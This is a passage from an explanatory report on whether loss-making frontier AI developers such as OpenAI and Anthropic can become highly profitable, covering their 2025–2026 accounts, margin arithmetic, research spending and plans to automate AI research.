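# Could loss-making frontier AI companies become highly profitable, and would that make AI harder to restrict?

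## The companies and their finances at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones discussed most are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their largest expense is compute, the computing power that they buy or rent as chips and data centres. They use it for training, which is building a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. Until 2026, the developers with no other business to fund them spent far more than they earned, and investors covered the difference. In 2026, Anthropic reported its first operating profit and then sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI continued to lose more than a dollar for every dollar of sales.

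Whether loss-making frontier AI companies can become rich matters to governments as well as shareholders, because a rich industry may be harder to regulate than a struggling one. This raises three questions. Could a frontier developer earn tens of billions of dollars a year in profit within a decade? What are the companies trying to produce with their enormous research budgets? And would rich, established developers make it hard for governments to restrict AI? Restriction here means a binding limit on how general or powerful a model may be, such as a cap on compute, a licence or a moratorium.

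### Who pays for frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on selling AI and have no other business to support them if customers or investors lose interest. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses, and it is especially strong among programmers. At the end of September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026.

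Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund AI research from their other businesses for as long as their managers and shareholders tolerate it. Google and Meta earn their money from advertising, and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the chatbot Grok, sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Each company could make a profit overall while losing money on AI, so its overall profit is poor evidence that its AI is profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such businesses to draw on, which makes them a better test of whether frontier AI can support itself.

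The two groups also trade with each other. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to buy about $121.3 billion of cloud computing from Google. SpaceX's AI division also supplies Anthropic with compute, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026). Some of Anthropic's spending is therefore income for its rivals, which can profit from its growth even if they sell no models themselves.

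### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI is privately held and does not have to publish accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the fullest view of its finances, based on audited statements for 2024 and 2025 that Zitron obtained. Zitron is a harsh critic of the industry, but the numbers are OpenAI's own, and he reports that the Financial Times verified them independently.

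| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Cost of revenue is the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is largely inference. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost but before research, training and overheads. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and cost of revenue of $7.50 billion, which left $5.57 billion, a gross margin of about 43%, up from 28% in 2024. OpenAI was therefore keeping more of each dollar of sales as it grew, and its losses came from expenses deducted after gross margin, such as research, training and overheads.

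Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all running costs, including research and training, before financing items and tax. OpenAI's costs came to $34 billion in 2025, and its operating loss was $20.9 billion. It spent more on research and development alone than it received from customers. Of that research spending, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimates that Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its spending overall.

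Net loss, the last measure, also includes financing items, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes. OpenAI had to add $41.55 billion to its operating loss because certain investor claims that could be exchanged for shares rose in value in the year it became a for-profit company. With interest and other small items, the loss reached $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of that to other holders of stakes in its businesses and the remaining $38.5 billion to itself. Press reports quote both totals, but neither measures how much money the business used up during the year.

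TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) errs in the other direction. It excludes the revaluation and presents a loss of about $8 billion as the better guide to OpenAI's underlying operations. That cannot be right, because the operating loss of $20.9 billion already excluded the revaluation.

News about these firms also often cites run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve. TechSpot reports that OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month at the end of 2025, a run rate of roughly $24 billion, although its revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run rate assumes that the latest month's revenue will repeat for a year. It is also not a standard accounting measure. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a site for investors in private companies, warns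 that some firms scale up revenue and others scale up bookings.

### Anthropic's three quarters

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and describe its business and finances in detail. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 under registration number 333-299633 and available on the SEC's website, updated the company's accounts to the end of September. The interim figures are unaudited, but they are more reliable than anything available on OpenAI's finances in 2026.

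According to Williams, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's run rate was a decent guide to its second-quarter revenue. The company disclosed in late May that its run rate had passed $47 billion, which SiliconANGLE (2026) converted to $11.75 billion a quarter, and actual second-quarter revenue was just below that.

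Anthropic's operating result fluctuated much more than its revenue. The company made $974 million in the second quarter, its first profit ever, but lost $693 million over the first half of the year, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.67 billion. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, as operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the return to loss. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Excluding only the donation charges, the quarter would have ended with an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The extra price of short-term compute is a real cost of growing quickly, because a company with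 more demand than it can serve has to find more capacity. Whether that cost fades depends on the long-term capacity arriving on time.

Adjusted operating profit is operating profit without certain costs that the company chooses to exclude. Anthropic excludes pay in shares and the donation charges, and on that basis its margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter was therefore about $2.5 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion, compared with a reported loss of $567 million. Donations account for $2.0 billion of the roughly $3.1 billion difference, and pay in shares, by subtraction, for roughly $1.1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 11%, which still circulates, from a Bloomberg report published before the amended filing. The adjusted figure still counts the costly short-term compute as an expense.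 Pay in shares uses no cash, but it is a cost to the owners, whose share of the company shrinks, and staff would want higher salaries without it.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same three months in which its adjusted margin was 15%. Nolan traces most of the loss to an accounting charge on the company's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so does the right to those shares, and the company must record the increase as a loss because on paper it owes the noteholders more, even though it pays out no cash. The net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz describes as the result of the stock going up and forcing a revaluation of notes that were, for practical purposes, already shares.

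Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion, despite the $80.7 billion net loss in the same months. By the end of September the company could draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Most of that came from investors rather than customers, but it means Anthropic can survive several bad years, provided it can meet or renegotiate its compute commitments, about $895.4 billion of contracts to buy computing power in later years.

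### OpenAI's widening loss

OpenAI began 2026 with more revenue than Anthropic but later fell behind. Its revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was up nearly 50% from the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss differ. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, explains that the lower figure is an adjusted loss that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which accounts for the gap.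 Revenue grew faster than the adjusted loss, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results need to be compared on the same measure. Including pay in shares, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the quarter and Anthropic lost $567 million. On each company's own adjusted basis, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion and Anthropic made about $2.5 billion. The gap is about $13 billion on either measure. Dina, also citing the Financial Times, adds that OpenAI's loss in this quarter exceeded all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding.

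Revenue is harder to compare. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. Some of the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion therefore comes from different accounting methods. This should have little effect on operating profit in dollars, because a company that counts the whole sale as revenue must also count the partner's cut as a cost.

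In October OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Four times its third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion, well below even the lower figure.

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned, according to reporting by The Information relayed by Dina. Cash burn can differ widely from operating loss in any one year, because pay in shares adds to the loss without using cash, while a deposit on a data centre uses cash long before it appears as an expense. Cash burn matters more for a company's survival, because a company fails when it can no longer pay its bills. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to close a funding round that had been scaled back to $20 billion, at a valuation of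 $1.25 trillion. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has put off its share listing until 2027.

### Anthropic's share listing

On November 17, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later, it announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

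Published totals for the money raised differ because they include different share sales. The 980 million shares sold for $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports as the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, bringing the offering to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC). Anthropic (2026) reported a total of $119.5 billion before fees, of which about $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling. The seven private buyers sell or manufacture chips, memory or cloud computing, which account for most of Anthropic's spending, so they have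 a direct interest in that spending continuing, apart from any return on their shares.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97, 17% over the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By early December the company's value had slipped to about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little power over the company. A single special share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. These arrangements would let its leaders forgo some profit, but the company still needs profit because it has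 promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute.

### What counts as highly profitable

"Highly profitable" here means an operating profit of tens of billions of dollars a year, or at least $20 billion, at one firm. Operating profit is the best available measure for this purpose because it is calculated after deducting the costs of research, training and pay in shares, and because a change in the company's valuation cannot swing it by $80 billion in six months. The profit must cover a full year, since one donation programme was enough to turn a good quarter into a loss. It must also be the whole firm's profit after all its research, which is a stricter test than whether one model earned back its cost.

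No company whose main business is selling AI is near that mark. Four quarters like Anthropic's best would produce $3.9 billion in profit, about a fifth of the lowest qualifying figure. The buyers who paid $83 a share valued the company at nearly 400 times that profit, which makes sense only if they expect profits many times larger.

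## Why a company can lose money while its models make money

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, argue that yearly accounts make their businesses look worse than they are. In their view, each model earns back what it cost to build, and the company loses money only because it is already paying to build a larger one. If they are right, large profits could appear within a year or two after training budgets level off.

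### The arithmetic of a growing training budget

Amodei made the argument with round numbers in an August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) quotes the passage at length. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. The model brings in $200 million in 2024, but the company spends $1 billion that year training the next one. The second model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the third costs $10 billion to train. The first two models each bring in twice what they cost to train, but the company reports a bigger loss every year.

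Suppose last year's model cost C to train and this year earns m times C after the cost of serving customers. If training the next model this year costs k times C, the company's profit or loss for the year is (m − k) × C. In Amodei's example, m is 2 and k is 10.

| Billions of dollars | Earnings of last year's model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
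| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026, if training costs stop rising | 20 | 10 | +10 |

The last row shows why investors might accept the losses in the other rows. Once the cost of a new model stops growing, k is 1 and the company earns C every year. Here C is $10 billion, so one year's profit would cover the $8.9 billion of earlier losses. The company makes money whenever k is below m, so with m at 2 it would still be profitable if its training bill grew by 90% a year.

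The same row also shows the danger, because the profit depends on the largest model doing as well as the small ones did. If the $10 billion model earned back only its cost, the company would break even in 2026 without recovering the $8.9 billion it had already lost. Amodei told his interviewer that models might stop improving, and that the company would then take a one-time loss on money it had spent for nothing.

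In February 2026, Amodei gave a more generous example on the Dwarkesh Podcast of how "each model makes money, but the company loses money." A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so m is 3 and the model makes a $2 billion profit. In the same year that the revenue comes in, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

Amodei argues that k must eventually fall because compute is growing about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by 10% to 20%, so training budgets will run into the size of the economy. The argument is sound about the long run, but it doesn't show when k will fall, and a company could run out of willing investors long before training budgets reach that limit. Altman described a gentler route in an interview reported by Search Engine Journal. He said inference will become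 a larger part of OpenAI's computing until the income from it exceeds the training expense. He added that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much.

### What the formula leaves out

In Amodei's first example, whether a model that "doubles its money" makes a profit depends on the gross margin. The example compares revenue with the cost of training and treats the cost of running the model as a detail. At OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of about 43%, revenue of $200 million leaves $86 million after serving costs, which is less than the $100 million the model cost to train. At a margin of 80%, it leaves $160 million.

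A company also has costs that aren't tied to any particular model, such as office staff, lawyers and salespeople, and these reduce its profit whatever m and k are. C has to include all research spending, not just the final training run, because developers run many experiments that fail or never reach a product.

The cost of serving free users is harder to classify. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference compute in 2025 on people who paid nothing. A company can count that compute as a cost of serving customers or as advertising. Counting it as advertising raises the gross margin by many percentage points but doesn't change how much the company spends.

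The formula also assumes that each model earns money for a full year. If a model that would earn twice its cost in twelve months stops earning after four, it brings in only two-thirds of its cost, and the company loses money on the model itself. Dubach's main worry is that open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, could match a $10 billion model within six months, in which case the second half of the year's income may never arrive.

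Much of what researchers learn while building one model helps them build the next, so charging the full cost of a year's research to a single model makes that model look less profitable than it was.

### What OpenAI's models earned

Altman told reporters over dinner in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference and added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). The audited figures that Zitron obtained support the first claim but contradict the second. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers. But even without its entire research and development budget, which covers much more than training, it would have lost $1.7 billion that year, because marketing and administration cost $7.3 billion. On the same basis, its loss fell from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 13% in 2025.

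The accounts also give rough values for m and k. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and had $5.57 billion left in 2025 after the cost of serving customers, so m was about 0.7. Its research budget rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, so k was about 2.5. In Amodei's example, the models are profitable and the loss comes only from the tenfold growth in training costs. OpenAI's costs grew far more slowly, but its gross profit in 2025 did not cover the previous year's research. Had it frozen research at the 2024 level, it would still have lost $2.2 billion before paying for marketing or administration. The estimate of m is crude, since some of the 2024 research will keep generating income after 2025, but m would have to be much higher to fit Altman's description.

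Sevilla and colleagues examined whether a single generation of OpenAI's models made money. OpenAI does not report results by model, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. They estimated revenue of about $6 billion over those four months, based on reports that monthly sales first passed $1 billion in July and were about $1.7 billion in December.

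They estimated inference spending from a report that OpenAI's margin after compute was 33% in 2025. That implies roughly $8.8 billion for the year, and they assigned about $4 billion of it to GPT-5's period, in proportion to revenue. They estimated staff costs from headcounts, salaries in visa filings and reports of $6 billion in share awards. Their shakiest assumption was that 40% of staff costs went on running models and the rest on research, which they based on how OpenAI divided its compute. This put the staff cost of running models at about $1 billion. Marketing added $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion.

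The gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. After subtracting the costs of staff, marketing and administration, but not research, the margin is about −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft roughly a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement. Sevilla and colleagues exclude that payment because they see it as dividing profits between two companies, which has little bearing on whether AI models are profitable in general.

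These are corrected figures. When Epoch AI first published the study in January 2026, it estimated the gross margin at about 50%, and people still cite that number in arguments about the industry. In March, Epoch AI raised its estimate of inference costs and stopped counting the computing for free users as a marketing expense.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 made a gross profit of about $2 billion during its four months as OpenAI's leading model. That did not repay its research, which they put at about $5 billion. They counted only what OpenAI spent between releasing o3, an earlier model, in April 2025 and releasing GPT-5 in August. In the formula, m was about 0.4. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to repay its research, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

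Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the choice of which research to count. Including the work done on GPT-5 well before April would raise the research bill, and excluding spending that will help later models would lower it. When they added GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but the research bill rose to more than $7 billion. They thought three more months of sales might be enough to close the gap.

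OpenAI's audited accounts, which came out later, support Epoch AI's main finding that OpenAI's models in 2025 did not earn back their research costs during their time in use. The accounts show a gross margin of 43% for the year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 30% for GPT-5's period, but they also show research spending of $19.18 billion, where Epoch AI had assumed $15 billion. With the audited figures, GPT-5's gross profit is about $2.6 billion and the research spending before its release is about $6.7 billion. The ratio is still about 0.4 because the two sizeable errors in the estimates cancel out.

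### Anthropic's margin above 80%

Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% in September 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026). After the company filed its prospectus in October, Palazzolo gave a figure of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Either margin would be good for most software companies. But the figure above 80%, like any gross margin, excludes training costs. It also excludes the revenue Anthropic shares with partners such as Amazon that sell its models through their clouds.

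Anthropic's filing makes it possible to include the cost of training. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches companies for investors, reports that compute and infrastructure for training and inference cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $17.0 billion, so 42% of it was left after those costs. That share was 52% in the second quarter, and costly short-term compute accounts for most of the fall. Sacra rightly warns that this is not a gross margin, but that makes it useful here, because it shows what is left after the company has paid for training.

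| Company and period | Costs deducted from revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 (Sevilla and colleagues) | Inference, including free users | About 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (audited) | Cost of revenue | 43% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (audited) | Everything except research and development | −13% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (Dina) | Serving costs, before partners' share | Above 80% |
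| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 (Sacra) | All compute, including training | 42% |

Several of these figures are called "gross margin", so people who cite conflicting ones are often disagreeing about definitions. Before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026), another investment research firm, used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That is much closer to the 52% left after all compute costs than to 80%.

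The gap between 80% and 42% also gives an idea of how Anthropic divides its computing. If serving customers took at most a fifth of revenue in the third quarter, it cost no more than about $3.4 billion. The rest of the compute bill, at least $6.5 billion or roughly two-thirds of the total, presumably went mainly to training and research. The split is approximate because it is based on a margin reported in September, which may not have held for the whole quarter.

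Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and 57 cents in the same months of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew thirteenfold while the compute bill grew more than fourfold. Amodei had described a different route to profit, in which compute spending levels off. In the formula, k stayed high and m overtook it. This is better for the company than a fall in k would have been, but it can last only while sales grow at least as fast as the compute bill.

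### Whether training is an investment or a running cost

OpenAI's accounts count research as an expense in the year the company spends the money. Someone who sees training as an investment, like building a factory, would instead spread a model's cost over the period in which it earns revenue. With the same cash flows, Amodei's hypothetical company makes a profit of $100 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025 under this method, but loses $800 million and $8 billion under ordinary accounting.

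Unlike a factory, a model doesn't last. Sevilla and colleagues liken models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, and GPT-5 stayed at the frontier for only four months. When an asset wears out in less than a year, spreading its cost over its life hardly changes the annual profit or loss. To keep its position, a company must spend roughly C again every year, so it makes little sense to call that spending an investment that will one day be finished. Only the extra (k − 1) × C spent on making the next model bigger than the last might count as such an investment.

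Patel put a version of this to Amodei, saying that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei did not dispute that a company must keep training. Altman had already conceded this at his dinner with reporters: "We will be always training the next thing." The disagreement is over the growth, and whether a company can choose to stop it.

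Amodei thinks growth will slow because extra training brings diminishing returns. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70% would add $20 billion to training and buy 1.4 times as much training compute. Since models improve roughly with the logarithm of compute, the gain would be small, and the company might do better to spend the money on engineers or on serving more customers. Patel replied that the gain from extra compute depends on what competitors are buying. A small improvement can be worth a great deal if it decides which of two models customers choose. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said in the same interview that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure," which suggests that it is not free to set its own k.

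Patel has the stronger argument about any single company. A developer that cut its training budget alone would save money for a few months and then lose customers. If all developers cut together, none would fall behind the others, which is one reason a legal limit on training might hurt their profits less than it first appears.

Even so, a company can keep paying for training indefinitely and still make large profits, and this is the stronger part of Amodei's case. In the steady state he describes, half of the $100 billion spent on compute each year goes on inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue. The other half goes on training, and the company still makes $50 billion. Revenue covers the whole compute bill whenever the gross margin (here two-thirds) is larger than training's share of compute (here one-half). This is true whether or not training counts as an investment.

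The main difficulty is buying the right amount of compute, because companies must order it long before they know how much they will sell. If customers in this example wanted only half as much as expected, revenue would be $75 billion and the company would lose $25 billion, though it would have plenty of idle compute for research. If they wanted more than expected, inference would take compute from research and profits would rise. Amodei therefore expects results to vary from year to year with the accuracy of the forecasts, and doesn't expect the industry to become profitable on a single date. A company short of compute can also rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, but the higher price reduces its profit.

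Anthropic already seems to meet Amodei's condition, since its gross margin of about 80% exceeds its training share of about two-thirds. In the third quarter its revenue exceeded its whole compute bill by $7.1 billion, but it reported an operating loss because its other costs came to $7.7 billion. Without the charges for matching employees' donations, those costs were still about $5.7 billion, or a third of revenue. The steady state leaves out such costs, which at the same rate would consume the entire $50 billion profit of a company with $150 billion of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues expect marketing, at least, to grow more slowly than sales. The cloud partners' share is less likely to shrink relative to revenue, because it rises with every sale they make.

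## What the research spending is meant to produce

There are two main accounts of what OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals hope to get from their research spending. In one, they want AI that can do most paid work, including the companies' own research. In the other, they are improving products that already sell, such as coding assistants. A limit on how general a model may be would cost the companies far more if the first account is right.

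### Where the money goes

A released model such as GPT-5 comes out of a final training run. Before that run, researchers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that goes to final runs. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research compute. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly the following year.

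The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations it took to train each model the companies had released. They converted these into dollars using the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. They compared each year's spending with the models released a quarter later, because a company pays for research before the model comes out. The margins of error are wide: the 90% range for Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video generator, runs from $5 million to $51 million. But even if all three shares were twice as high, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending.

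The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, those reports also indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for serving customers or final training runs.

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024, according to its audited accounts. Roughly $0.5 billion of that went on final training runs, $4.5 billion on other research compute, and the remaining $2.8 billion on staff, data and everything else. The final runs, which are what people usually mean by "the cost of a model", were therefore about 6% of its research spending. In 2025, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research, of which $8.6 billion went to recipients other than Microsoft, including researchers' pay, data and any compute from other suppliers.

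Epoch AI has also broken down total spending, including the cost of serving customers, at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Anthropic's figures come from reports in The Information about projections made near the end of 2025, and they do not separate staff costs from other costs.

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
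|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included above | 27% | 15% |

This breakdown has no separate line for data or for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. A developer might ask a model to fix a bug in a copy of a company's software. Some of the cost appears under compute, because generating data and running the simulations both use chips. The rest is spread across staff and other costs, so the table doesn't show how much a company pays to teach its models particular kinds of work.

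Anthropic's filing combines research and customer computing in one expense. That expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $18.8 billion in the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share of roughly two-thirds in the third quarter of 2026 comes from a different and cruder calculation, but it gives no sign that research's share fell as sales grew.

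OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. For 2028, it expected to spend $121 billion on compute for research alone and to burn $85 billion in cash, even with sales nearly double the previous year's, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. The $121 billion is more than six times OpenAI's entire research budget for 2025. That forecast dates from the spring of 2026. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 has since risen to about 80% above plan, so the 2028 figures may well be out of date.

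### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The definition is unusual in measuring intelligence by paid work. Meta has named its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs, after AI that would far exceed the best human minds. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is vaguer, stating that the company's public purpose is to develop and maintain "advanced AI" responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

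Aims this broad are weak evidence of how a company spends its money, because they help with recruiting and fundraising and no one can say when a company has missed them. The companies' plans for automating their own research are more specific. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's own work in stages. Staff first used chatbots for short pieces of code, then agents that edited whole files. They now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In a future stage, "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, because each model would help to make a better one.

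Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the business plan. In his paraphrase, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. A prospectus has to list anything that might go wrong, but his reading fits what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

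Anthropic went further in its amended November filing. Rijo quotes a new passage in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting it would trigger extra requirements under the company's safety policy. The warning is a forecast based on internal estimates and on expectations for models that Anthropic had not yet released.

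### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company has reached this goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

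By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. These numbers measure how much the agents run, and an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

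OpenAI's evidence on results is more mixed. Agents succeeded more often between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though researchers also had much more compute. The agents were good at fixing problems with internal systems, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with such problems. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal, since an intern also needs supervision. OpenAI has given itself 18 months to take the large step from there to a researcher that decides what to work on.

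In October, Epoch AI's Edelman and Emberson reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Their method lets the growth rate change partway through, so the result applies to the latest stretch and not to the whole year. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing daily use of about $50 per researcher in April and $150 in June, then several flat weeks, then a steep climb to about $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model caused the jump, and the next jump may have to wait for another one. Monthly doubling can't last long in any case, because a year of it would multiply spending by about 4,000.

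OpenAI says it wants automated research partly because it expects the work to lower the cost of advanced AI and help with safety research, though it acknowledges that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Companies also have a commercial reason to automate research, because most research money goes on finding out what works. A company whose agents find out faster could release a better model sooner or build an equally good one for less.

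### Wages as the prize

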